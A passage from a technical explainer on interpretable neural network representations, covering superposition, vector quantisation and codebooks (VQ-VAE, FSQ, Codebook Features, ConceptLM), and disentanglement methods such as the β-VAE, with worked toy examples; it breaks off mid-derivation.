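# Neural networks built with discrete, disentangled and modular internal representations

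## What do discrete, disentangled and modular mean inside a neural network?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the program's errors on example data. When the trained network processes an input, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers, which are unlabelled in most networks. Researchers have tried to make these numbers understandable, mostly by making them discrete, disentangled or modular.

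### Layers, hidden states and the residual stream

A network computes in steps called layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A network's hidden state is the list of numbers it holds at one layer while processing one input. A list of two numbers marks a point on a plane, and a list of a thousand marks a point in a thousand-dimensional space, which is why researchers describe directions in a hidden state.

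The transformer is the design behind current language models. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and sends the vectors through two alternating kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens. The other kind, multi-layer perceptrons or MLPs, work on each token separately. Neither kind replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it:

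h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added, and layers pass information to each other only through it. They also point out that rotating the whole stream, and rotating the weights that touch it to match, would leave the network's behaviour unchanged, so no single coordinate of the stream is special. The same isn't true of individual neurons inside an MLP, where ReLU acts on each number separately.

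Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the residual stream as it has dimensions, so the neurons have to share dimensions.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Superposition means storing more features than there are neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Two independent features, f₁ and f₂, are each 1 (present) with probability p and otherwise 0 (absent). The network stores both in one number, h = f₁ − f₂. Decoding the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h) gives an error only when both are present, because then h = 0 and both look absent. This method recovers a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's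 variance, or about 95% when p is 5%. Purely linear decoding recovers half, however rare the features are.

Networks learn such arrangements in training. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a small network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were rare, it stored more of them, but they interfered with one another. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calculates this interference for five directions arranged as a regular pentagon. If two neighbouring features are present, a reading of the first gives 1 + cos 72°, about 1.31, instead of 1. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) links storing features this way to compressed sensing, an older signal-processing technique for recovering long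 but mostly empty signals from few measurements.

In a pentagon of this kind, each of the two neurons responds to several unrelated features, so a label on either neuron would mislead. It is less certain how far this explains large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition in those models as a hypothesis, and cites work in which neurons came to respond to several features even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

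### One toy network, three properties

Suppose a network receives camera images of one object and tracks its colour, red or blue, and its shape, cube or ball. Let c be 1 for red and −1 for blue, and let s be 1 for a cube and −1 for a ball. The network might use any of these three hidden states.

| Object | Separate numbers (c, s) | The same, rotated by 45° | One code number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 0 |
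| Blue ball | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) | 1 |
| Red ball | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) | 2 |
| Blue cube | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) | 3 |

A state is discrete if it comes from a finite list. Every state in a digital computer meets this definition, but the property helps only if the list is short enough to study entry by entry. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 2^65,536 possible values, which is far too many. Each of the three states in the table comes from a list of four, which is short enough. A designer can force a short list on a larger network by vector quantisation, which replaces each hidden state with the nearest entry in a learned list, or with a sum of a few nearby entries.

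A state is disentangled if each underlying factor of the data has its own variable. The separate numbers for colour and shape meet this definition, but the single code number doesn't because it carries both factors. No single cut-off on the code number separates the colours, since they alternate along the line. A state can therefore be discrete and entangled. It can also be disentangled without being discrete. If the object can take any hue between red and blue and any form between cube and ball, with one number for hue and another for roundness, the state is disentangled but has no finite list of values.

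In the rotated state, each neuron responds to both colour and shape. Shi and colleagues note that such rotations keep the two feature directions at right angles and lose no information. The state is therefore disentangled if "variable" means a direction, but not if it means a neuron. The residual stream's axes are arbitrary, so only the definition based on directions makes much sense there.

*Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (2018) divides disentanglement further into modularity (each number carries information about at most one factor), compactness (each factor occupies only one or a few numbers) and explicitness (one can determine each factor's value precisely from the state). A representation can be modular but barely explicit, for example if a number depends on colour alone but is so noisy that it gives the right colour 55% of the time. *Measuring Disentanglement*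 (2020) reports the same pattern in an experiment. *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023) concludes that the definition should include modularity and explicitness but not compactness.

Compactness should not be applied too strictly, because some factors need more than one dimension. Hue on a colour wheel is one factor, but storing it without a jump where the wheel closes takes two numbers. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) therefore allows a factor to have several dimensions. Under the paper's definition, no network could disentangle the rotations of an object in three dimensions, because they do not break up into independent parts.

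That use of "modularity" describes the numbers in a state, but the word can also describe the parts of a network that produce and use those numbers. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) defines this kind of modularity as a correspondence between strongly interconnected components and the functions they perform. So a module is a part that does one kind of work and that an engineer can remove, reuse or replace with limited effect on the rest of the network.

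Suppose the toy network computes its pair (c, s) from a hundred earlier neurons, each of which feeds both numbers. The state is discrete and disentangled, but the network is not modular, because removing any of those neurons damages its tracking of both colour and shape. Now suppose a vision part passes continuous numbers that blend the object's properties together to a speech part, which names the object in English. This state is neither discrete nor disentangled, but the network is modular, because an engineer can swap in a speech part trained to name the object in French without changing the vision part.

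Some proposals combine these properties. *Modular Machine Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which disentangled representation, modular architecture and symbolic reasoning are interdependent components. Combining them is a design decision, and evidence for one component is not evidence for the others.

### Building structure in, or explaining afterwards

A designer can impose such structure during training, or an analyst can look for it in a finished network. Imposing it lets a person inspect what the network actually runs, rather than an approximate description of it. But it may also make the network less capable, because superposition lets a small network represent more features than it otherwise could, and a rule against superposition removes that benefit.

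Disentangling some neurons may also just move the mixed features elsewhere. An activation function called SoLU, from 2022, multiplies each neuron's input by that input's share in a softmax, a formula that gives most of the weight to the largest number. Inputs of 4, 1 and 1 become roughly 3.64, 0.05 and 0.05, so one neuron dominates. With SoLU, more neurons end up with a single recognisable meaning. But Barez and colleagues report that the small outputs still carried many mixed features, and that a later rescaling step could amplify them again. Their survey also reports that transformers trained with most weights fixed at zero are less capable but easier to interpret, though this trade-off improves in larger models.

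Explaining a network after it has been trained leaves the network unchanged. It works on the systems people already use, and it can find features that no designer would have listed. In the early 1990s, Giles and colleagues studied recurrent networks, which take in a sequence item by item. They sorted a network's continuous hidden states into discrete groups and used these to describe the network as a finite-state automaton, a short list of states with rules for moving between them.

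Such a description can look right and still be wrong about the mechanism. A faithful explanation describes what the network really computes, beyond matching its outputs on a few examples, and this is hard to achieve. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool, rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so high scores on those evaluations are weak evidence that the dictionary has found the network's own features. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits, the small sets of neurons and connections said to carry out one behaviour, typically explain 60–80% of that behaviour.

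Built-in structure only partly avoids this problem. Code number 2 is discrete by construction, but someone still has to show that it stands for a red ball and that the rest of the network uses it that way.

### Decoding, ablation and transplant

Researchers decode information from a hidden state by training a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict some property from the state. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the state contains information about that property. A powerful probe can also succeed by memorising, so Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on randomly assigned labels and counting only how much better the first one performs.

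Decoding a property from a network's state doesn't show that the network uses it. Suppose the toy network holds (c, s) but only has to report the colour. Its last layer computes 1 × c + 0 × s and outputs "red" if the result is positive. A probe can read the shape from this state with perfect accuracy, but the shape has no influence on the output because its weight is zero. Perhaps the shape is left over from earlier layers that needed outlines to find the object.

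Ablation reveals the difference. It means switching off part of a network, usually by setting activations to zero or to their average, and measuring which behaviour gets worse. Setting the first number to zero leaves the network unable to tell red from blue, while setting the second to zero changes none of its answers.

Ablation can also miss a number that the network uses. Suppose the network stores a second copy of the colour, so that the state is (c, s, c), and the last layer adds the first and third numbers. Switching off the first number then changes no answer, because the copy is enough, and a careless analyst would conclude that the first number does nothing.

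A transplant can detect this case. It replaces all or part of a hidden state with the corresponding numbers from another run or another network, and tests how the receiving network's output changes. If we insert the first number from a run on a red cube into a run on a blue ball, the last layer adds 1 and −1, gets zero, and produces no answer. If we transplant the first and third numbers together, the network answers "red". Transplanting only the first number creates a state with two conflicting colours, which never happens in normal running, so the result proves that the first number can affect the answer but is weaker evidence of how the network ordinarily behaves.

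Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on a six-level scale, with decoding near the bottom and causal intervention near the top. To reach the last level, an explanation must predict the outcome of interventions it was not fitted to. For the toy network, the explanation "it adds the first and third numbers" meets that standard because it predicts the outcome of both transplants.

### The argument for readable interfaces

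An interface is the point where one part of a system passes an intermediate result to another, together with the format and meaning of that result. One argument for studying interfaces first is that their formats have to become stable during training. For a speech part to name objects correctly from a vision part's output, a given vision state has to mean the same thing every time. An analyst who works out the format can then read every message that crosses the interface, including combinations that never came up in the analysis. Ten factors with ten values each allow ten billion possible messages, but a disentangled format needs only a hundred dictionary entries, one for each value of each factor. Editing should be easier too, since a change to the message reaches the receiving part through the channel it already uses.

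Research on transformers offers some support for this. *Talking Heads* found that some layers in two language models write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, and later layers read them from there. On a larger scale, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) accompanies research that describes a small, changing set of internal representations, which correspond to the concepts a model is working with and feed into many later computations.

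The argument assumes that the network has parts with boundaries between them. Ordinary training rewards correct outputs and does nothing to prevent one part from depending on a number deep inside another if that number is useful. Pfeiffer and colleagues report mixed findings on whether ordinary networks divide into modules. A stable format can also be hard to read. If it consisted of a billion arbitrary codes, each with a fixed meaning, the receiving part could use them without difficulty, but an analyst would have a billion entries to look up.

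### Combining results and reconciling them

When several parts or several networks produce intermediate results, those results must be combined. Sometimes they are complementary. If one network detects that an object is red and another that it is a cube, a disentangled state has a place for each result. Pfeiffer and colleagues give the real example of Guaraní, which has no annotated data for training a grammatical parser. Engineers can instead train one module on the language and another on parsing, then use them together.

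No arrangement of slots can make two contradictory results both true. If one network outputs 1 for red and the other outputs −1 for blue, the average is 0, which stands for neither colour. The result can be worse with code numbers. If one network outputs 0 for a red cube and the other outputs 2 for a red ball, the average is 1, which stands for a blue ball, even though both networks had the colour as red.

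Reconciling the colour reports requires information that the states do not contain, above all how reliable each network is. Suppose the network reporting red is right 90% of the time and the one reporting blue is right 60% of the time. If red and blue objects are equally common and the two networks make errors independently, the odds favour red by 6 to 1. The independence assumption is the most doubtful, because two networks that learned from the same mislabelled photographs will tend to make errors on the same objects.

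## Can a network compute with a finite set of codes?

The toy network used a handwritten list of four code numbers. With vector quantisation, a network learns the list during training. The learned list is called a codebook, and each vector in it is a code. Engineers were already using vector quantisation to compress signals in the 1980s. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the VQ-VAE, a neural network with vector quantisation built in, and most later work on discrete hidden states starts from that design.

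### Picking the nearest code

The VQ-VAE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then rebuild it. An encoder turns the input into a vector z. The quantiser measures the distance from z to every code and passes on only the closest one, e. A decoder then rebuilds the input from e. For an image, the encoder produces a grid of vectors and the quantiser picks a code for each, so the image becomes a grid of code numbers.

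For example, a codebook could have four codes of two numbers each, for the toy network's red cube, blue cube, red ball and blue ball. Suppose the encoder outputs z = (0.8, −0.6).

| Code | Vector | Squared distance from z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (red cube) | (1, 1) | 2.60 |
| 1 (blue ball) | (−1, −1) | 3.40 |
| 2 (red ball) | (1, −1) | 0.20 |
| 3 (blue cube) | (−1, 1) | 5.80 |

Code 2 is the closest, so the decoder receives (1, −1). The difference between the object's colour value of 0.8 and the code's value of 1 is lost.

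### Training past the choice

Training needs a gradient, which measures how much the error changes when a number changes slightly. Choosing the nearest code makes the encoder's gradient zero almost everywhere, so it can't be used to train the encoder. For example, if the encoder's first number moves from 0.8 to 0.81, code 2 is still the nearest, so the decoder receives the same vector and the error doesn't change.

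The straight-through estimator avoids this problem by skipping the choice of code in the backward pass. It copies the gradient at the decoder's input, unchanged, to the encoder's output. Suppose the reconstruction error for this image is (q₁ − 0.7)², where q₁ is the first number the decoder receives. At q₁ = 1 the gradient is 0.6. With a step size of 0.1, the copied gradient lowers the encoder's first number by 0.06, to 0.74.

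That gradient is calculated at the point (1, −1), not at the encoder's actual output. At 0.8 the gradient would have been 0.2, so the step goes in the right direction but is three times too long. It can also go the wrong way. If the error were (q₁ − 0.9)², the copied gradient would push the number down when it should go up. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes these gradients as biased but effective. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (Fang, Mou and colleagues, 2026) shows why it helps for the state and code to be close. For smooth error functions, the squared mistake in the gradient grows at most in proportion to the squared distance between them.

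Copying the gradient past the codebook leaves the codes themselves with no gradient, so the VQ-VAE adds two terms to its training loss:

L = reconstruction error + ‖sg[z] − e‖² + β‖z − sg[e]‖²

The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes training treat the quantity in brackets as a constant. The codebook loss, in the middle, pulls the chosen code towards the state. The commitment loss, on the right, pulls the state towards the code, which stops the encoder's output from moving away faster than the codes can follow. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2 gave much the same results.

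In the example, the codebook loss is 0.20 and the commitment loss is 0.05. One step moves code 2 from (1, −1) to (0.96, −0.92) and leaves the other three codes unchanged. If we treat the encoder's output as directly adjustable, the reconstruction and commitment losses together move it from (0.8, −0.6) to (0.75, −0.62). Real training adjusts the encoder's weights, which in turn changes the output. Many later systems drop the codebook loss and set each code to a moving average of the states recently assigned to it. Van den Oord and colleagues also described this alternative.

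### What the codes of the VQ-VAE captured

On small photographs, the VQ-VAE used 4.67 bits for each number in the image, while an otherwise similar autoencoder with continuous states used 4.51. Restricting the state to a finite list of codes therefore made compression about 3.5% worse. An earlier discrete method used 5.14 bits. On larger photographs, a 32 × 32 grid of codes from a codebook of 512 stored each image in about 1/43 of its original bits, and the rebuilt images looked only slightly blurrier.

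The speech experiments give more evidence about what the codes mean. The researchers trained a VQ-VAE on raw recordings, with no transcripts, and then matched each of its 128 codes to the phoneme (a basic speech sound, such as the "b" in "bat") that most often occurred with it. This dictionary gave the right phoneme 49.3% of the time, against 7.2% for always guessing the most common one. When they decoded one speaker's codes with another speaker's label, the words stayed the same and the voice changed. The codes clearly carry speech content, but the dictionary is wrong about half the time, so a single code doesn't reliably identify a phoneme. According to a footnote in the paper, one reason may be that the encoder and decoder can make a code's meaning depend on the codes before it, which improves compression but makes individual codes harder to interpret.

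### Codes that go unused

In the worked example, only the nearest code moved, and this causes the main practical problem with codebooks. Suppose the encoder drifts early in training until the first number of every state is positive. Codes 1 and 3, which stand for the blue objects, are now never the nearest, so they get no updates and stay where they are. The network then uses only the other two codes and cannot record colour.

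When a network leaves most of its codes unused, researchers call it codebook collapse. *Soft Convex Quantization* (2023) gives the basic intuition, that codes near the data get the updates and the rest fall further behind. *Beyond Stationarity* (2026) and *NSVQ* (2026) add that the encoder keeps changing while the unselected codes stay fixed. When Fang and colleagues gave the plain method 65,536 codes for photographs, it used only 0.2% of them, or about 130. A choice among 130 codes carries about 7 bits, compared with 16 for the full codebook.

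A common remedy for an unused code is to reset it to a state from the current batch of data. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) reports that such resets improved reconstruction, and that shortening the codes from 64 numbers to 16 while adding more codes improved it further. Other methods add randomness to the choice of code early in training, so that more codes are used.

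Another group of remedies links the codes so that they move together during training. In *Addressing Representation Collapse in Vector Quantized Models with One Linear Layer*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) compute every code by multiplying a basis vector by one shared matrix. An update to the matrix moves all the codes at once, including those that no state chose. The extra matrix doesn't expand what the codebook can express, because the product of two matrices is another matrix. It changes only how the codes move during training, which is enough to prevent collapse. The field has still not settled on a cure. *Transporting Quantiles to Codebook* (October 2026) lists collapse among the unresolved problems and proposes another method, which learns a smooth mapping from evenly spread codes to the network's states.

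### Splitting the state, or rounding it

Product quantisation splits the state into pieces and gives each piece its own small codebook. Two codebooks of 256 codes provide 256 × 256 = 65,536 combinations, but the network stores only 512 codes and uses each one far more often than it would in a single codebook of 65,536.

Finite scalar quantisation (FSQ) replaces the learned codebook with a fixed grid of codes, so the codes cannot lag behind the encoder during training. In *Finite Scalar Quantization*, Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023) reduce the state to a few numbers, usually fewer than ten, squash each into a fixed range and round it to a whole number. With three levels per number, the rule is round(tanh(z)), so a state of (0.2, 1.5, −2) becomes (0, 1, −1). Some work on disentanglement also restricts each number to its own small set of values. Rounding blocks the gradient just as a codebook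 does, so FSQ also uses the straight-through estimator.

A network can also add up several codes from one codebook. Counting the possible choices of codes gives the number of states each scheme can express.

| Scheme | Number of states | Example | States in the example | Vectors stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One codebook of K codes | K | K = 65,536 | 65,536 (16 bits) | 65,536 |
| Product quantisation, M codebooks of n codes | n^M | 2 codebooks of 256 | 65,536 (16 bits) | 512 |
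| FSQ, Lᵢ levels for number i | L₁ × L₂ × … | levels 8, 8, 8, 5, 5, 5 | 64,000 (about 16 bits) | none |
| Sum of k different codes out of C | C! / (k!(C − k)!) | 8 out of 10,000 | about 2.5 × 10²⁷ (91 bits) | 10,000 |

Mentzer and colleagues replaced the learned codebook in existing image systems with FSQ and lost only 0.5–3% on the usual measures. In one image generator, FSQ used all of its 1,000 grid points, while the learned codebook used 81% of its 1,024 codes, and image quality was nearly identical. In their tests, learned codebooks got worse beyond about a thousand codes, while FSQ kept improving.

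A learned codebook can still fit the states better than a grid. Suppose the states all lie along the diagonal from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). A grid with two levels for each number has four points, and two of them, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), are far from the data. A learned codebook can put all four codes on the diagonal. Fang and colleagues prove that this advantage grows when the states occupy few of the available dimensions. They also compared the schemes on the same frozen encoder, with 65,536 possible states each. The best learned codebook had an average squared error of 0.201, against 0.209 for product quantisation and 0.231 for the best rounding method. Members of the same group had developed the winning codebook methods, both of which avoid collapse.

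A difference in training helps reconcile the two results. Mentzer and colleagues trained the encoder together with the grid, so the encoder could learn to spread its states over the grid's points. Fang and colleagues froze the encoder, so its states could not adapt to the quantiser.

Full use of a codebook is also a poor measure of success. In the frozen-encoder comparison, FSQ used 100% of its states and had an error of 0.272, while a learned codebook with moving-average updates used 65.5% of its codes and had a lower error of 0.217. Across the methods, the quality of the rebuilt images correlated almost perfectly with the error (a rank correlation of 0.996) but only loosely with code use (−0.540).

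### Codebooks at every layer

The VQ-VAE has one codebook, between an encoder and a decoder that are ordinary networks. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) asked whether a transformer could work with codebooks throughout, hoping to make its internal computation readable. They inserted codebooks at every layer of already trained models, then trained the models further to adjust to them.

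Each codebook sits at the output of an MLP or of an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, just before that output joins the residual stream. It compares the state a with every code c by cosine similarity, a·c / (|a||c|), which depends only on direction. It then passes on the sum of the k most similar codes. For example, if the four codes are red (1, 0), blue (−1, 0), cube (0, 1) and ball (0, −1), and k = 2, the state (0.8, −0.6) is most similar to red and ball, so the codebook outputs their sum, (1, −1). Each code here stands for one property, and the sum combines the properties.

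Their main test used a machine with 100 numbered states. From each state, the machine can move to 10 others, which the researchers chose at random when they built it. A four-layer transformer read random walks through the machine, digit by digit, and had to predict what came next. Each of its MLPs output 128 numbers, too few for each of the 686 combinations of state and following digit in the data to have its own neuron.

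With k = 1, many codes each represented a single state. For example, code 2543 in one of the MLP layers was active on the 0 of state 40. When such a code was active, the machine was in the matching state 97.1% of the time on average. Tamkin and colleagues also picked the best single neuron for each state, using a threshold that caught the same share of that state's appearances as the code did. Those neurons averaged 70.5%.

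They then replaced the active codes in the MLP layers with codes for a different state partway through a run and let the network continue. Over 500 random transitions, its predictions moved most of the way to those that fit the new state. When they swapped in codes for a state together with its next digit, the predictions matched the new state almost completely. This transplant, like the one described for the toy network, is much better evidence than the precision figures because it shows that later computation uses the codes. Swapping codes in a single MLP layer had little effect because the network kept the information in several layers, much as the toy network kept two copies of the colour.

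The network that produced these clean codes had lost much of its ability to do the task. It made valid moves only 63.65% of the time in these tests, compared with 96.77% for the same design without codebooks and 10% for picking a state at random. With codebooks on the attention heads alone, 96.39% of moves were valid, so the damage came from quantising the MLPs as well. A shortage of codes can't explain the damage, since each codebook had 10,000 and most went unused, with the first MLP layer using only 11.

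### The price in a language model

Tamkin and colleagues also put codebooks into a language model with 410 million parameters and trained it on Wikipedia articles. With codebooks on the attention heads and k = 8, it predicted the next token correctly 46.68% of the time. Without codebooks it scored 50.52%, and a plain model with 160 million parameters scored 46.75%, so adding the codebooks reduced accuracy about as much as removing three-fifths of the parameters. Raising k to 64 brought accuracy back to 48.44%. Codebooks on the MLPs did worse, at 42.47% even with k = 100, but splitting each MLP output into 16 pieces with separate codebooks raised this to 48.46%. With codebooks, the 410M model generated text at about half its normal speed using a fast search method, and at under a third without one.

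Adjusting the whole network was essential. When the researchers froze the original weights of the 410M model and trained only the codebooks, accuracy was 31.22%. An analyst who reads the codes is therefore studying a network adapted to use them, and the findings may not hold for the original network.

The codes gave some control over the topic of the model's writing. The researchers found codes that were active throughout texts on one topic and switched them on while the model wrote. Football normally came up in 7.5% of the model's texts. This rose to 47.5% when they put 18 football codes into eight attention heads, replacing on average just over two of the eight active codes in each head. It rose to 95% when they filled all eight places in each of those heads with copies of a football code.

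### Predicting codes to make models better

The largest language models with codebooks in 2026 use them for a different purpose, to create a harder training task than predicting the next token. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConceptLM, which averages the hidden states of each group of four tokens into one vector, called a concept. Product quantisation splits each vector into segments and gives each segment its own codebook. A separate part of the network predicts the next concept, and the model adds this prediction to its token states before it predicts the next tokens.

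"Concept" here is a technical term for a summary of four tokens. Nobody trains it to match a human idea, and the papers do not try to show that it does.

The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), from Shanghai AI Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, scales the method to 8.9 billion parameters and 5.73 trillion tokens of training text. It cuts each concept into 32 segments and gives each segment a codebook of 128 codes. The network stores 4,096 codes, which can combine in 128³² = 2²²⁴ ways.

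NCP-ArchPreview builds on the open language model OLMo-3-7B and reached that model's final training loss after 51.3% of the training tokens. Its average benchmark score was 2.45 points higher than OLMo-3-7B's after the main training stage and 0.59 points higher after a second stage, when it scored slightly lower on programming. However, it is a bigger model than OLMo-3-7B. In a shorter comparison with a plain model of equal size, it came close to the plain model's loss with 85% of the computation.

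It is less clear how much of this is due to the codes. In a small ConceptLM, average accuracy was 39.6% with ordinary next-token training alone and 40.3% with the two code-related losses added. Adding only one of the losses made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues also trained an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B, further. It scored 47.6% as a ConceptLM and 47.5% after equivalent training without concepts.

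These systems also don't compute with a finite set of codes, because the concept they predict is a weighted average of codes. If the toy network gave a weight of 0.7 to code 0, which is (1, 1), and 0.3 to code 2, which is (1, −1), it would pass on (1, 0.4), which is not in the codebook. The part that predicts concepts also reads the averaged vectors of earlier concepts from before quantisation. The systems pick the nearest code only to fit the codebooks to the data. A weighted average can carry any amount of continuous detail. Van den Oord and colleagues ran into this problem in 2017, when they tried to train with a gradual version of quantisation. The decoder always learned to undo the softening, and no real quantisation took place.

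The codebooks affect what NCP-ArchPreview writes. Its developers retrained only the codebooks and the layers that predict codes, about 17 million parameters, on mathematical text. The average score on two mathematics benchmarks rose from 30.56 to 34.83, and general ability did not decline. So the codebooks are a useful place to adjust the model, but someone would still have to find out what any one of the 4,096 codes stands for.

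### Fitting codes to a finished model

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents VQLC, a method for interpreting a language model without changing it. VQLC collects hidden states from the model's last layer and trains a small VQ-VAE to compress and rebuild them. Tokens whose states share a code form a group, which the analyst reads to guess what the code represents.

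VQLC competes with ordinary clustering, and its clearest advantage is lower memory use. With 500,000 token states, it needed 2.54 GB and standard K-means needed 17.52 GB, though K-means was slightly faster. Hierarchical clustering, a more thorough method, used 229 GB at 200,000 tokens and failed beyond that.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the groups matter to the model by removing each group's direction from the hidden state and measuring how much the model's confidence in its answer changed. VQLC had the largest effect in six of nine combinations of dataset and model that used RoBERTa, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and K-means in the other three. Most of the gaps were small. On news articles with Llama 2, the change was 0.028 for VQLC, 0.026 for hierarchical clustering and 0.010 for K-means. The test shows that the direction has some influence, but it can't show that the model itself sorts its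 states into these groups, because the model doesn't use the codes in its computation.

| Method | What the rest of the network receives | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| VQ-VAE | One code for each position | Compression and generation |
| Codebook Features | A sum of k codes | Readability |
| ConceptLM, NCP-ArchPreview | A weighted average of codes, added to continuous states | Performance |
| VQLC | The original hidden state, unchanged | Readability |

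### Does one code have one meaning?

The training losses don't require each code to have a single purpose. A code is useful if it reduces error, and it can do this while serving two unrelated purposes at different times, provided the surrounding layers can distinguish the two cases.

In the 100-state machine, several states often shared a code, especially in the later layers. Tamkin and colleagues found that states with a common code tended to have similar continuations. The code therefore has a kind of meaning, but it relates to what the network is about to output, and a person who labelled it after the states that activate it would get a puzzling list. The same layer could also hold different information at the first and second digits of a state, so a label that was right at one position might be wrong at the next.

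A single concept can also be spread over several codes. The football experiment used 18 codes across different attention heads, so switching one off may not remove the topic of football. The word on which a code is active can be misleading too. In a small model trained on children's stories, a code related to fighting was active on the word "the" next to "quarrel", but not on "quarrel" itself.

A codebook can be too coarse to give each category its own code. In a small study, *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) fitted eight codes to the states of a frozen video model, V-JEPA 2, and compared pairs of action categories that differed in properties such as grip or object shape. The categories shared the same few codes in slightly different proportions, so a code carried between 0.036 and 0.117 bits of information about the category, out of a possible 3. Sharing was hard to avoid with only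 eight codes, so the result is weak evidence about larger codebooks.

A finite list of codes doesn't guarantee that the codes are meaningful, but it does mean that an analyst can finish checking them. The analyst can collect every context in which code 2543, for example, is active, label the code, and then swap it into other runs to see whether the label predicts the outcome. With a continuous state, the analyst must first decide which directions to look at and how strong a value has to be to count as active.

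### Do sums of codes bring the complexity back?

Choosing 8 codes out of 10,000 gives about 2.5 × 10²⁷ possible sums, too many to study one by one. As with disentangled messages, this isn't necessary if each code contributes the same thing in every sum. But a network could also use codes 1 and 2 together for happiness and codes 1 and 3 together for cars, an example Tamkin and colleagues give. They argue that picking codes by simple similarity makes such elaborate schemes difficult to learn. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly. A direct test would swap one code in many sums and check whether the effect stays the same. In the football experiment, replacing only some of the eight codes in each head worked about half as often as replacing all of them, which suggests that the codes left in place also influence what the model writes.

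The trade-off is clearest in the 100-state machine, where the researchers varied k. Valid moves rose from 63.65% with one code to 76.32% with 4, 91.53% with 16 and 95.82% with 128, though the size of the codebooks also varied. At k = 128 the network had nearly recovered its performance and was still discrete, but its list of possible states was no longer short. It added up 128 codes at each MLP, as many as the MLP has output numbers. Choosing 128 codes from 20,000 can produce about 2¹¹¹² different sums, whereas the MLP's 128 output numbers could take only 2⁵¹² values if each were rounded to 4 bits.

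The count for the language model is similar. It has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, and every head adds 8 codes, for a total of 3,072 codes per token. Its MLPs still write ordinary continuous vectors into the same residual stream.

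## Can each underlying factor be given its own internal variable?

A codebook makes a hidden state discrete, but it doesn't separate colour from shape. Researchers who study that separation mostly use computer-generated images, because they know every factor that produced each image. One common dataset, dSprites, has 737,280 small black-and-white pictures, one for each combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. The network trains on the pictures without labels, and the researchers then use the labels to score how well its variables separate the factors.

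### The β-VAE

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, introduced the first widely used method. It adapts the variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder that adds noise to its hidden state. For each variable, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a noise level σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from the normal distribution with that mean and spread. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I))

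The first term is high when the decoder gives the original image x a high probability. The KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image is from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, spread 1), which would be the same for every image and so carry no information. For one variable with mean μ and spread σ, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). This is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 2.31 when μ = 1 and σ = 0.1. An ordinary VAE has β = 1. With β = 4, the penalty for the second variable is 9.23, so the variable is worth keeping only if it raises the first term by more than that.

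Higgins and colleagues expected that a network under this pressure would describe the images as efficiently as possible, using a separate variable for each independent factor. To test this on dSprites, they took pairs of images that shared one factor, averaged the differences between their hidden states over many pairs, and trained a linear classifier to identify the shared factor from the average. The classifier was right 99.23% of the time for a β-VAE with β = 4 and 61.58% for an ordinary VAE. The β-VAE used two variables for rotation, apparently the sine and cosine of the angle.

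A high β also blurs the rebuilt images, which *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) attributes to information lost in the narrower bottleneck. The network may also drop a factor completely. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) describes models with β = 4 that ignored a cube's rotation and instead drew a cylinder of the right colour in the right place. If β is higher still, the bottleneck has too little capacity for all the factors, and the network mixes them again.

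### Why images alone cannot settle the answer

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled images cannot by themselves determine which variables are the true factors. Two variables are enough to show why. Suppose each image depends on an object's size z₁ and brightness z₂, which are independent and follow standard normal distributions. Now rotate them by 45°, as in the toy network:

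u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

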